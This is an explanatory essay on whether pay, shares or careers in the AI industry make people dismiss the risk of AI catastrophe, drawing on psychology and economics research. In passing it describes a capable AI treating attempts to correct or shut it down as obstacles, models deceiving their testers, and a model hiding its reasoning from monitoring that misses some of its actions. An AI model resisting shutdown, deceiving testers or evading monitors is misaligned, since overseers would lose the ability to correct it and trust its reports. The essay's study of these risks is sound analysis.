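# How financial and job dependence on the AI industry affects belief in AI danger

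## What the claim says and what would test it

Researchers, company executives and the wider public disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Many who warn of the danger say that earning a living from AI keeps people from believing in it, while people with nothing to lose readily accept the warnings. Others reply that those who give the warnings also stand to gain, because the warnings help sell products, books and research proposals. Surveys of researchers, the conduct of company staff, opinion polls and funding records can help test these claims, but only once it is clear what each claim predicts.

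### The danger argument in brief

The usual argument that AI is dangerous starts with companies trying to build AI that can do whatever a human mind can do. Progress is unlikely to stop at the human level, because computers run faster than brains and engineers can enlarge them at will. A system that does long, difficult work well has to keep pursuing an objective around obstacles. Developers train the system instead of writing that objective by hand, and although they can watch how it behaves, they have no reliable way to check what it has come to aim at. If the aim is wrong and the system is far more capable than people, then people who try to correct it or switch it off are obstacles too. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, lays out these steps. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments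 step in soon.

Other people who take the argument seriously give lower or less settled figures. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, has at different times said 10% within twenty years and more than 50%. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) presents a more guarded version, in which AI systems take over AI research, progress speeds up sharply, and humans lose both the opportunity and the skill to oversee it. Extinction is the most extreme of the possible outcomes. The paper also lists reasons this might not happen, including the time that physical experiments take and the chance that AI speeds up safety research too. Hinton is a co-author, as are Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, two of the frontier AI companies (the firms that build the most capable general models).

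### Sinclair's remark

People who make the claim about dependence usually quote Upton Sinclair, the American novelist and socialist who ran for governor of California in 1934 and lost. In the San Francisco Chronicle of 11 December that year, he recalled telling campaign audiences how hard it is to make a man see a point "when his salary depends upon his not understanding it". A contributor to LINGUIST List traced the newspaper printing and found a similar thought in the British writer C. E. M. Joad as early as 1922. The quotation site WIST (2020) places the line in Sinclair's 1935 book about the campaign and notes that people often credit it to H. L. Mencken. Climate campaigners adopted the line before AI researchers did. Al Gore gave it two pages of *An Inconvenient Truth*, according to DeSmog's *Climate Change Denial Explained*.

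Yampolskiy (2021), a computer scientist, applied the claim to AI in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of people's reasons for doubting the danger. He likened the industry's conflict of interest (a private interest that could distort a judgement others rely on) to the one behind the past assurances of tobacco and oil companies. He also blames expertise in the wrong branch of AI, ignorance of the literature, and acquaintance with only the weaker arguments. Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, is more hesitant. He writes that "a cynic" might offer Sinclair's line. He grants that most AI researchers get money from large technology companies, directly or through philanthropies, but he thinks there are also more innocent explanations, namely that people are bad at forecasting exponential change and at fearing what they have never experienced.

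### The builders, as their critics explain them

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work at MIRI, are among the writers most alarmed about AI, but they do not press the salary explanation hardest. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, first acknowledges that incentives matter. In its example, a researcher who sees the danger is deciding whether to join OpenAI. If she stays away, OpenAI probably destroys the world anyway, and if OpenAI closed, Google would do it. If she joins, she earns a six- or seven-figure salary and, if everyone survives, a share of the winners' power and fame. Each person therefore has an incentive to join, although together they bring about the disaster.

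Yudkowsky and Soares call this "somewhat overdoing things". They find some truth in it, and cite Elon Musk, who said in June 2025 that he joined the race because it was happening with or without him and he would rather take part than watch. But they doubt it is the main factor at most of the companies, and they add several others.

The first factor is habituation, in which people get used to a risk. Bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, whereas AI researchers give personal estimates of 10% or more for the chance of catastrophe, which they call "p(doom)". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given 10 to 25%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, but hardly anyone would board a plane with those odds. The supplement's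 best parallel is anaesthesia. For more than two decades after the 1950s, anaesthetists tolerated death rates over a hundred times today's, although they had studied the problem extensively. According to the account that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, they had grown used to a rate that looked good by the standards of health care.

Another factor is optimism, like that of a first-time contractor who promises at most a 20% chance of trouble. Shallow belief also plays a part, because what people say in public, what they tell themselves and what they really expect to happen can differ. Yudkowsky and Soares see this in Sam Altman's 2015 remark, made before he co-founded OpenAI, that AI would probably end the world but there would be great companies in the meantime. The last factor is the kind of person who founds an AI company. Some people in 2015 thought the technical problem might be as hard as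 a rocket launch, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that none of them founded OpenAI.

Yudkowsky and Soares spoke to several of the founders beforehand, so they have some first-hand knowledge, but they label much of the rest as guesswork and did not measure anything. Their list also omits the possibility a sceptic would put first, that some people inside the companies looked at the argument and found it weak. Sinclair's line has the same gap, because "understanding" something assumes that it is true. Nielsen (2025), who is himself worried about superintelligence, writes in *ASI existential risk* that he thinks many people dismiss the risk because they find a "rogue" machine implausible, a reason that does not depend on their salary.

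### Two halves, and what counts as a stake

The claim is that people with a stake in the AI industry resist the argument that AI is dangerous, and that people without a stake accept it. Either part could be true without the other. People without a stake serve as a control group. If bus drivers dismiss the danger as often as engineers at Anthropic do, then the engineers' pay is a poor explanation for their dismissal. There are early reasons to doubt that people without a stake accept the argument. Tegmark meets denial among non-technical people too, and Yudkowsky and Soares recall that in 2015 anyone who raised the subject seriously got puzzled looks.

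The first half of the claim can only describe a tendency, because a stake in the industry doesn't make belief in AI danger impossible. Some company heads and staff warn about it in public. *AI Industry Leaders*, a collection of quotations compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, includes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

A stake here means pay, shares, grants or career prospects that would shrink if people accepted a given belief about AI danger and acted on it. Salary is often not the largest stake. Frontier AI companies also pay staff in shares that vest, meaning that staff come to own them in stages. If a company promises an engineer $4 million in shares, vesting in equal yearly parts over four years, and she resigns in protest after the first year, she keeps $1 million and gives up $3 million. Career prospects are harder to value in money. A specialist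 in training very large models has few places to use that skill, and a ban on such training would hurt all of them.

Academics have stakes too. Some hold company posts or shares alongside their university jobs, and others need grants. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that five of the seventeen people who wrote one article on AI policy had undisclosed ties to for-profit firms. The five included a Meta vice president and several company founders. Access to data is a less obvious stake. Much of the data on how far AI has automated AI research exists only inside the companies, as Chan and colleagues point out, so an outside researcher who wants to study it may need a company's goodwill.

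By the same definition, a person whose salary, donations or book sales depend on alarm about AI has a stake in that alarm. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that around 2015 talented executives could raise tens of millions of dollars by calling AI a world-ending issue. They answer the wider charge that the warnings are marketing in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, where they say that whether talk of danger is profitable has no effect on whether the danger is real. This is correct, and likewise a sceptic's shares in AI companies have no effect on whether the sceptic is right.

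Money is not the only possible influence either. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in AI, describes his own change of mind in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023). He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on losing control of AI and followed its reasoning, yet went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". He says the conclusion was painful because it called into question the value of his work and his view of himself as someone who does good. But he also thought then that human-level AI was decades to centuries away. ChatGPT and GPT-4 led him to revise that estimate to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. His case fits both a threat to his self-image and a response to new evidence, and his own account includes both.

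### How a stake can show itself

People don't lose pay for privately believing that AI is dangerous, but saying so or acting on it usually costs them money. A financial stake can therefore affect what people believe, say and do in quite different ways.

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants to reach, usually without noticing. For example, an engineer might read one paper in which a model deceived its testers and another in which it did not. She spends an hour looking for flaws in the first but accepts the second after reading one page.

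Selection is a difference between groups that arises when people with certain beliefs join, stay or leave, without anyone changing their mind. For example, suppose two graduates receive the same offer from a frontier AI company, and the one who is worried about AI danger declines while the unworried one accepts. If many candidates choose this way, the company's staff will be less worried than the people who turned it down.

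Silence means that a person believes AI is dangerous but does not say so publicly, because saying so would hurt them. For example, a manager might tell her husband that she puts the chance of catastrophe at one in five, but talk only about productivity on a conference panel.

Justification means accepting that the danger is real but concluding that one's own work on AI is still right. For example, a researcher might tell his friends that AI may well kill everyone, but that if he quit, someone more careless would take his job. Qureshi introduces a podcast interview with a writer who has had long off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier laboratories. The gist is that the researchers acknowledge the risks and build anyway, for reasons ranging from hope for humanity to the conviction that nobody can stop the technology. Yudkowsky and Soares report that researchers also say China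 will otherwise get there first, and observe that nobody gave this reason when OpenAI began.

Depending on the AI industry for money or a job does not prove anyone wrong. A graduate who is calm about AI danger may have judged it correctly, and a careful researcher may do more good by staying in the job than by leaving.

### What would count for and against

If people with a stake in the AI industry resist believing that AI is dangerous, the industry's staff should be less worried than comparable outsiders, their views should shift when they join or leave, and people with larger stakes should deny the danger more strongly. The exact predictions depend on which process causes the resistance.

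| | Staff against comparable outsiders | On joining or leaving | As the stake grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated reasoning | Less worried, even in anonymous answers | Worry falls after joining and rises after leaving | Worry falls |
| Selection | Less worried, even in anonymous answers | Any change of view comes before the move | Worry falls only if worried people turn down or give up the largest packages |
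| Silence | Less worried in public; the gap narrows or closes in anonymous answers | Leavers speak up, though their belief is the same | Public warnings become rarer |
| Justification | Similar worry, more approval of the work | New reasons for the work appear after joining | Reasons for carrying on become firmer |

The claim depends on who counts as "comparable". A company engineer and a philosopher differ in training, age and daily contact with the systems as well as in pay. The engineer should be compared with someone of the same field and seniority whose income would survive a halt to frontier AI. Even then, something other than income could explain a gap in belief. Staff see things that outsiders cannot, so if they are less worried, they may have good reason to be.

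If company staff in an anonymous survey worried at least as much as their academic peers, that would be strong evidence against motivated reasoning and selection as general explanations. It would also be evidence against motivated reasoning if people's estimates of the danger stayed the same after they joined the companies and after they left, or if engineers with millions in unvested shares gave the same answers as contractors paid by the hour. Neither of these two results would count against selection, which doesn't require people to change their minds or worry to vary with the size of the pay package. All of these results are compatible with silence, the explanation that staff don't voice their worries publicly. That explanation would have no support if staff gave the same answers in an anonymous survey as to a journalist, and still gave them after leaving and selling their shares.

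The idea of justification needs stricter limits, because it can be used to defend the claim against any result. An insider who denies the danger is said to be rationalising, one who admits it and stays is said to be justifying himself, and one who leaves is said to show only that the calm people remain. If all three cases count as support, the claim predicts nothing. An insider who sincerely gives a 25% chance of catastrophe has to count as evidence against the idea that salaries prevent belief, whatever work he does. His case could still support a narrower claim about conduct if most people who share his estimate but have no stake judge the work to be wrong.

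The second half of the claim is that people with no stake in the industry will widely accept the danger. A yes to a pollster who asks whether AI could end humanity is weak evidence of acceptance. The evidence is stronger if people give the danger a substantial probability, rank it near the problems they already vote on, and hold to that after hearing the other side. They may also agree for reasons unconnected with the argument. Qureshi's summary attributes the public backlash against AI less to technical concerns than to distrust of concentrated corporate power, and someone who fears for her job has her own interest in thinking badly of the technology. The second half fails if most people without a stake hear the whole argument and still think the danger is remote. It would be almost as strong evidence against it if they agreed with every step but placed AI near the bottom of their worries.

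## Why a stake might change what people believe

People cannot choose to believe that a dangerous AI system is safe. If a salary changes someone's belief, it must do so indirectly, by influencing which facts the person looks for, remembers and checks. Psychologists and economists have proposed several explanations for this effect, which also imply that it has limits.

### Belief bends where the evidence leaves room

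In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed several decades of experiments and distinguished two motives that people bring to a question. People who want to be accurate think longer and consider more possibilities, while people who want a particular answer search their memory for facts and rules that support it. The second group don't notice that they would have recalled different facts if they had wanted a different answer. For example, a student who hopes to do well may recall her good marks more readily than her bad ones, and then feel that her confidence came from sound reasoning.

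People want a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and if they cannot find one, they give up the conclusion they wanted. Kunda writes that people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits".

Kunda found this bias in her own caffeine studies. Participants read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. That difference alone doesn't show bias, since heavy consumers might already have thought caffeine was harmless. But Kunda also tested men, who presumably held the same prior opinions and had nothing to fear from the article, and their caffeine consumption made no difference to how convinced they were. It made no difference among women either unless the article described the health risk as serious, so the extra doubt appeared only in people who had something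 important to lose if the article was true.

In a follow-up by Sherman and Kunda, people read a detailed description of a study linking caffeine to the course of a serious disease. Those who had reason to dislike the result rated the methods as less sound. They still recognised which parts of the method were strong and which were weak, but rated the strong parts lower than other readers did. If AI engineers reason like this, their stake might lower their estimate of the risk from AI from 20% to 10%, but probably not to zero.

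A stake can also make people think harder. Kunda discusses experiments in which students read arguments for an unwelcome policy, such as higher tuition fees. Students who expected the policy to affect them were harder to persuade with weak arguments than other students, but easier to persuade with strong ones. Kunda suspected that some bias went undetected because no group that wanted the policy read the same arguments. Still, the result fits poorly with Sinclair's line, since the students with more to lose were more responsive to strong arguments.

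The argument that AI is dangerous is uncertain enough that people's wishes can influence what they conclude. No experiment can yet settle whether a system far more capable than people would resist correction, and prominent scientists disagree about it. An engineer who would like to feel calm can point to real considerations, such as that physical experiments will slow AI research down or that safety research may speed up too. A campaigner who lives on donations from worried people can likewise collect every report of a model deceiving its testers. Nothing in Kunda's account implies that reassurance is more prone to bias than alarm.

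Kunda thought the evidence that wishes affect conclusions was strong, but she called the case for her explanation, the biased search through memory, "by no means ironclad". In one experiment she describes, people still judged unwelcome research more harshly after being told to be objective, but not after being asked how they would have judged the same study if it had come out the other way.

### The price of peace of mind

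*The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982), by the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens, describes how a comforting belief can later lead workers in a hazardous industry to make a serious mistake. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash, such as "I am a sensible person" and "I have chosen a job that may maim me". Akerlof and Dickens assume that people care about what they believe as well as what happens to them, that they have some control over their beliefs, and that a belief tends to last once adopted. In their model, no safety equipment exists at first, so the workers can either live in fear or persuade themselves that the job is safe. When good equipment later goes on sale, the workers who persuaded themselves do not buy it.

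Suppose an unprotected worker has a 1 in 200 chance each year of an injury that would cost him $400,000, an average loss of $2,000 a year. He can do nothing about the risk in the first year, but in the second he can buy a guard for $1,500 that removes it. If he accepts that the job is dangerous, he suffers fear in the first year that is as bad for him as losing $3,000, then buys the guard, for a total loss of $4,500. If he tells himself that the job is safe, he feels no fear and buys no guard, and his average loss from injury in the second year is $2,000. (The first-year injury risk is the same either way, so both totals omit it.) Denial leaves him $2,500 better off, even though the guard he refuses is worth more than its price. If the second-year risk were 1 in 50, his average loss from denial would be $8,000, and he would do better to face the danger.

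Akerlof and Dickens used this reasoning to defend safety laws. If the government requires the guard, the worker pays $1,500 and keeps his peace of mind, which costs him less than either of his own options. For an AI engineer, a law that slows her company down might play the same role as the guard. If she has spent several years calming herself about her work, she will see little need for the law when someone proposes it.

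Workers in ordinary dangerous jobs seem to notice the danger. Econlib, an online economics library, describes a study of 496 workers in which 24% of those in industries with five or fewer disabling injuries per million hours worked considered their jobs dangerous. In industries with forty or more, such as logging, all of them did. The economists Kip Viscusi and Charles O'Connor describe a similar pattern in *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (1984). Workers take jobs whose risks they do not fully understand, learn about the risks from experience, and quit if the experience is too bad for the wage. A logger can call his job dangerous and still underestimate the danger, so these findings do not rule out some denial. But they are evidence against the idea that people commonly persuade themselves that a hazardous job is safe.

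Loggers see colleagues get hurt, and this corrects their beliefs about the danger of their work. AI engineers see models misbehave, but people disagree about whether those failures are evidence of extinction risk. If the argument for danger is correct, the accident that proves it may leave nobody alive to learn from it. AI engineers therefore mostly lack the experience that corrects loggers, and denial could last longer among them.

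### When denial spreads and when it corrects itself

A worker who refuses a guard mainly hurts himself, but in a company one person's mistakes also affect colleagues. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how this changes what people believe. In the model, everyone on a joint project receives the same bad news. Each person can accept it and stop investing effort, or explain it away and carry on. Explaining it away preserves hope, which is pleasant for a while, but leads to bad decisions. How much each person wants to explain the news away depends on what the others do.

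A bank that issues ordinary mortgages might earn less in a mild recession but still make a profit on its lending. An employee who ignored the bad news and kept lending would then do the bank some good. By making the truth less unpleasant for his colleagues, his denial would make them more likely to accept it.

Now suppose the bank is buying securities that may be worthless. A colleague who ignores the warning signs buys more of them and deepens everyone's eventual loss. That makes the truth worse for the others, which gives them more reason to avoid it, so denial spreads. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". It can happen without anyone copying a colleague or inferring anything from a colleague's confidence, because they all saw the same news.

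The model gives an exact condition for when a group can get stuck in either state. Let q be the chance, before any news arrives, that the project is sound. Let H be the value of a person's effort if the project is sound and L its value if the project is flawed, with L negative. Let d be the share of each person's result that depends on colleagues. If

(1 − q)(H − L) < d(−L),

then there is a range of people's appetite for hope in which realism and denial can each sustain themselves. The left side represents the temptation to deny bad news that exists whatever colleagues do. The right side is the harm that colleagues' denial causes. Take a project that is 90% likely to be sound, with H at 10 and L at −5. The left side is 0.1 × 15, or 1.5, and the right side is 5d, so the condition holds once colleagues determine more than 30% of each person's result. Below that level, the group has only one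 stable way of thinking.

In this model, a worse potential disaster encourages realism by making a person's own mistakes more harmful, and it also encourages denial by making colleagues' denial more frightening. Sufficiently bad news ends the denial in a loosely connected group, but when members share a common fate, worse news can push people who had been realistic into denial.

Bénabou's description of the enterprises most at risk, written about banks, Enron and NASA, also fits frontier AI companies well. These companies work on new and complex technology that usually pays off but occasionally could end in disaster, and their staff have specialised skills and reputations that are hard to take elsewhere. Staff who hold unvested shares depend even more on their colleagues' judgement.

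But the mechanism applies to people outside the companies too. Bénabou lists global warming among the problems that people cannot escape and have little individual power to change. Reckless AI developers also worsen the prospects of a bus driver, who cannot escape the consequences, so she too has a reason to ignore the danger. Her motive is weaker because she has no shares that make the optimistic outcome especially attractive, but she can do even less about the danger than an engineer can. If most people without a stake turn out to ignore the danger, this model can explain that without reference to salaries.

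Bénabou also shows that beliefs tend to spread from managers to workers. A worker can lose his job because of a manager's bad decisions, whereas a worker's misplaced optimism does the manager little harm, so the worker's attitude to bad news follows the manager's. Once people have committed themselves, they don't want to hear from a dissenter, even if they would all have agreed beforehand to protect one. Bénabou sees this as a reason to set up whistle-blower protections before there is any bad news to suppress.

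### The engineer who is wrong dies too

One objection is that AI engineers should have a strong incentive to judge the risk of extinction correctly, because they would die along with everyone else. A tobacco executive, by contrast, might ignore harm to his customers.

People can misjudge a danger even when their lives are at risk. Kunda mentions people who play down the early symptoms of skin cancer and may die as a result. Those patients could save themselves by seeing a doctor, but an engineer who recognises the danger from AI can do very little to protect herself. She therefore has even less personal incentive to judge the danger accurately.

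Suppose an engineer would earn $2 million more over the next few years by staying at a frontier AI company than by taking the best job outside the field. Suppose also that the danger is real, and that the chance of extinction would fall by one in a million if she left and nobody replaced her. Both figures are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the second.

If she cares only about herself and values her life at $10 million, quitting improves her own chance of survival by an amount worth $10 and costs her $2 million. She should therefore stay whether or not the danger is real. Learning the truth would not change that decision, so accuracy gains her almost nothing there, while a comforting belief makes every working day more pleasant. An accurate belief might help her with other decisions, since someone who expects a catastrophe within ten years may save less for retirement or think differently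 about having children. But quitting is a worse form of protection than the guard available to the worker in the hazardous industry, because it costs $2 million and removes almost none of the risk.

The result is very different if she cares about other people. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so reducing its probability by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average.

| | Average number of lives saved if she leaves | Value of one life at which leaving is worth $2 million |
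|---|---|---|
| Selfish engineer | 0.000001 (her own) | $2 trillion |
| Altruistic engineer | 8,000 | $250 |
| Altruistic engineer, if a replacement cancels 99% of the effect | 80 | $25,000 |

An altruistic engineer would have to value a stranger's life at less than $250 for the money to justify staying, so she cannot dismiss the question of whether AI is dangerous as irrelevant to her decision. If she wrongly believes that AI is safe, the mistake leads to thousands of deaths by her own reckoning, which gives her more reason than the selfish engineer to be accurate. But she also has more reason to avoid the question, because the truth would be much more painful for her if it meant that her work endangers everyone she wants to help.

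Most people fall somewhere in between. Imagine an engineer who values her own life at $10 million and a stranger's at a thousandth of that, or $10,000. If nobody would replace her, leaving is worth $80 million to her and she should leave. If a replacement would cancel 99% of the effect, leaving is worth $800,000 and she should stay. Her decision depends on whether she believes someone else would do the job, even though her estimate of the danger is the same in both cases.

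AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) argues that people can knowingly take such risks. In one example, someone must choose between deploying the largest model so far and trying to call off the project, and thinks there is a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one. This person cares a great deal about humanity's future, but not ten times as much as about a career, so a heavy blow to the career outweighs a 1% risk to everyone. Most of the harm from extinction would fall on other people, and believing that others will deploy the model anyway makes the remaining harm look smaller still. Similarly, a salary can keep people working on something they consider dangerous without changing their beliefs about it.

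A chief executive's decisions might shift the risk by far more than one in a million, so accurate beliefs about it matter more to him, even if he is selfish. But he usually also has more wealth and status to lose.

### How a company can differ from its staff

Selection can also leave a company with staff who think the danger is low. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss the risks of AI, explains how. It starts by observing that, financially, a company loses no more by destroying the world than by going bankrupt. A company that counts only money should therefore choose a 10% chance of destroying the world over a certain loss of 20% of its market share. It may take that risk even though its employees would all prefer to lose the market share.

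Hiring is one way this can happen. Suppose the true risk is 10%, and five candidates estimate it at 1%, 3%, 6%, 15% and 25%, which averages to the true figure. If only candidates with estimates below 5% join, the staff will sincerely put the risk at 2% on average. The company can end up with such a staff without asking anyone about extinction, because worried candidates may turn down the offer, or interviewers may prefer people who seem enthusiastic. Bénabou mentions an economic model with a similar result, in which managers with strong convictions attract employees who already share them.

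Departures can have the same effect. An employee who objects may lose her job to someone who doesn't, and the project then continues without her. Unless she can coordinate with her colleagues and with the people who might replace them, complying seems rational. If she leaves anyway, the average level of worry among the remaining staff falls.

The post also describes how a company can divide information among its teams. Suppose one team knows that a model sometimes hides its reasoning, another knows that it will soon have access to the internet, and a third knows that the monitoring software misses some of its actions. Anyone who knew all three facts would be alarmed, but if the teams rarely talk, each can hold accurate beliefs while nobody sees the danger. According to the post, no one has to plan this, because competition favours companies whose habits protect their income. The post presents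 these mechanisms as possibilities and does not claim to have measured them. Its writer asked readers for pointers on how much each one matters in practice.

One commenter who replied, leogao, describes working at OpenAI and thought that selective hiring was "very real". Many people who worry about extinction refuse to join, the commenter wrote, and many who do join become stressed and leave. People also say that if they stopped, someone else would do the work. But leogao doubted that divided information mattered much, and said that people don't really get fired for caring about extinction, with one possible and complicated exception. More often, they leave because they feel sidelined. The commenter guessed that the vast majority of OpenAI staff did not regard extinction from AI as a serious possibility, and that most did not really take human-level AI seriously either.

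This is one person's impression of a fast-growing company, and leogao gave no survey or count to support it. It has some value as a first-hand account that does not flatter the employer. It supports selection more than divided information, but also suggests an explanation that has little to do with either. In leogao's view, most people at OpenAI see their work as just a job, and think about their families, their colleagues and whether they enjoy what they do. If that is right, many of the staff, like most people elsewhere, have barely considered the danger argument, so they are not resisting it.

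The account also fits poorly with Bénabou's prediction that staff adopt their leaders' attitude to bad news. Another participant found it baffling that company heads warn of extinction while most of their employees are unconcerned. Leogao answered that managers find it very hard to make employees believe particular things. Employees may also pay more attention to the fact that their leaders keep building AI than to the warnings.

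Someone else in the discussion thought that justification was at least as important as any of the mechanisms in the post. Employees often believe that their company's survival makes the world safer, because a leading company can argue for good laws and show competitors that safety measures are cheap. This could be true of a given company, but the commenter was troubled that people at so many companies believe it. They cannot all be right, because not every company can be more responsible than the average of its rivals.

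The discussion also includes a warning that this kind of theory can be hard to disprove. If an investigation finds no sign that a company filters out worried people, a critic can always reply that the filter is more indirect, hidden in something like "culture fit". Still, if people who accept and people who decline the same offers are equally worried, that should count against selection.

### The estimate and the decision

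If Kunda is right that wishes influence beliefs most when there is little evidence, a stake should affect an engineer's belief about how much difference she personally makes more than her estimate of the danger. She can partly check her estimate against surveys, her colleagues' opinions and perhaps a figure that her chief executive has given in public. She has almost no way to check how much difference she makes, because nobody can observe what would have happened if she had resigned.

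That belief can also reverse her decision. If she thinks her presence lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, then by the calculation above her staying saves 8,000 lives on average, and she also earns the extra $2 million. Whether she should resign or stay therefore depends on a tiny number that nobody can check, even if her altruism and her estimate of the danger don't change. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who takes the danger seriously and went to work at Anthropic, has publicly explained his choice. Such reasoning may be correct, but it is also where a wish to keep the job would most easily influence what someone believes.

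The theories therefore allow for justification, which Sinclair's remark does not cover. A survey that asked staff only for the probability of catastrophe would not detect this justification.

Researchers would learn more by asking about a halt that binds every company. An engineer who sees no danger has no reason to support one. An engineer who sees the danger and stays only because others would do the work anyway should support it, even though it would end her job. An engineer who accepts the danger but still opposes the halt may doubt that governments could enforce it, or may think the benefits of AI are worth the risk. Her stake could influence either judgement without changing her estimate of the danger.

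## Studies outside AI of people who hold or are given a stake

People who work at AI companies chose to apply there, so a survey that finds them less worried about AI danger than university researchers cannot show whether the job changed their views or less worried people were more likely to take it. Outside AI, researchers have sometimes avoided this problem by assigning people a stake at random or by studying cases where chance gave them one. Other researchers have studied the people involved in tobacco and mortgage finance, two industries whose reassurances turned out to be wrong.

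### Chosen and assigned stakes

For any one person, let Y₁ be the estimate of danger she would give if she had a stake, and Y₀ the estimate she would give if she didn't. Nobody can observe both. A survey can only compare people who hold a stake with other people who don't, and the gap between their averages has two parts:

gap = [average Y₁ − average Y₀, both among holders] + [average Y₀ among holders − average Y₀ among non-holders]

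The first bracket is the effect of the stake. The second is the difference that would exist even if nobody had a stake, which includes selection and differences in training or age. Suppose a survey finds that engineers at AI companies put the chance of catastrophe at 8% on average and academics put it at 20%. The survey measures only the total gap of 12 points. If the same engineers would have said 14% had they never taken the job, the job explains 6 points of the gap and earlier differences explain the other 6.

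If a coin toss decides who gets the stake, the people who get it and the people who don't would have the same beliefs on average without it, so any gap beyond chance is the effect of the stake. But experimenters can usually afford to give only small stakes for short periods, and winning $100 of shares in a lottery is different from spending ten years building a career that depends on an industry.

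### Arguing for a side

A lawsuit creates a simple stake, because the plaintiff wants a high award and the defendant wants a low one. Trials are expensive and risky, so both sides should prefer to settle. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) asked why many don't. In one set of asbestos suits, plaintiffs received only 37 cents of every dollar the two sides spent.

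The experiment used a dispute over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Participants played the plaintiff or the defendant and tried to agree on a settlement. Some learned their side before they read about the case, and others learned it afterwards.

All the participants knew their side by the time they negotiated and had the same reasons to bluff. Bluffing alone would therefore not make those who learned their side before reading the case more biased than those who learned it afterwards. That difference would be expected if people read a case differently once they know which side they are on. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) favour this explanation in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, a review of their own and their co-authors' research. They trace the bias to selective evaluation of information, and report that it causes negotiations to fail and that correcting it makes failure less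 common.

In an earlier experiment of the same kind, undergraduates and law students at two universities predicted the value of the claim and judged what settlement would be fair. Both answers favoured the side they were playing, and the size of this bias strongly predicted which negotiations would fail. Participants in these experiments did not choose their sides, so selection cannot explain the results. The experiments are good evidence that a stake changes belief, at least when people hold it for only a few hours.

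Babcock and Loewenstein also describe a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which found a similar bias about what was fair. That evidence is weaker because union negotiators chose their side and may have said what would help them in the next round of talks.

The order of reading may matter for AI too. A researcher who studied the danger argument as a student and later joined a frontier AI company resembles a participant who read the case before learning which side to favour, while someone who first met the argument as an employee resembles a participant who already knew. If the same effect occurs, the second employee should be more dismissive of the argument than the first, even if their pay is the same. The difference would probably fade, because new evidence about AI arrives every month and both of them read it as employees.

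Debating competitions resemble the work of persuading the public. Shortly before each debate, the organisers randomly assign experienced debaters to argue for or against a motion. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied international competitions and found that debaters talked themselves into the side they had drawn. Their beliefs about relevant facts shifted to suit that side, and they became more confident in their position. A 2019 draft by Schwardmann and colleagues also reports that the debaters' attitudes shifted.

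Schwardmann and colleagues paid debaters for accurate answers, and multiplying that payment by ten did not remove the effect. A debater who privately knew the truth would have had good reason to stop pretending. An hour of hearing the other side's arguments did not remove the effect either, although the shifts were smaller than those in laboratory experiments. The debaters therefore seem to have changed what they believed a little, not just what they said. Wanting to convince others was enough to cause this change, even though they had nothing to gain financially from one side being true.

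On this evidence, people who argue about AI for a living should end up more certain than the facts warrant, whether they are lobbyists for a frontier AI company who say the risks are manageable or campaigners at an organisation like MIRI who say they are not. Most engineers at AI companies are not in that position, because their job is to build systems and many rarely have to defend the company to outsiders.

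### Receiving property

A stake in property may affect beliefs more slowly. Squatters occupied land in a poor suburb of Buenos Aires more than twenty years before economists wrote up the case. Congress later passed a law to take the land from its owners and give it to the families living there. Some owners accepted the government's compensation, but others fought it in the slow Argentine courts, and the families on their plots had to wait for legal titles. Whether a family got a title therefore depended on a landowner's decision, not on anything about the family.

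Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky (2007), in *The Formation of Beliefs*, compared squatter families who by luck received land titles with those who did not. Squatters with titles reported beliefs more favourable to a free market, including materialist beliefs, such as that money is important for happiness. Higher earnings are unlikely to explain the difference, because Galiani and Schargrodsky (2005) found in a companion study that titles did not raise families' labour income and only modestly improved their access to credit.

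But they also found that titled families invested more in their houses, had smaller households and gave their children a better education. The title changed how people lived, so it may have changed their beliefs through experience. A woman who improves her house because nobody can now evict her learns something about what effort achieves, and she can draw a conclusion from that without deceiving herself. Similarly, if an engineer at an AI company worries less after two years of watching models follow instructions, the job has changed her belief, but her income may have had nothing to do with it.

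The squatters were also answering a very different kind of question from whether something is dangerous. Whether money matters for happiness is partly a question of values, so no answer can be shown to be wrong.

*Valuing Peace* (Jha and Shayo, 2019) examined something closer to a financial stake in a dangerous dispute. About six weeks before the Israeli election of March 2015, Jha and Shayo randomly chose 1,036 of 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters and offered them assets worth about $50 or $100. The other 309 were offered nothing. Most of the assets tracked a share index, a bank or a telecoms company, some Israeli and some Palestinian. A smaller group received vouchers to invest. Each week people could trade a tenth of their holdings, and they lost that tenth if they entered no decision, which gave them a reason to pay attention.

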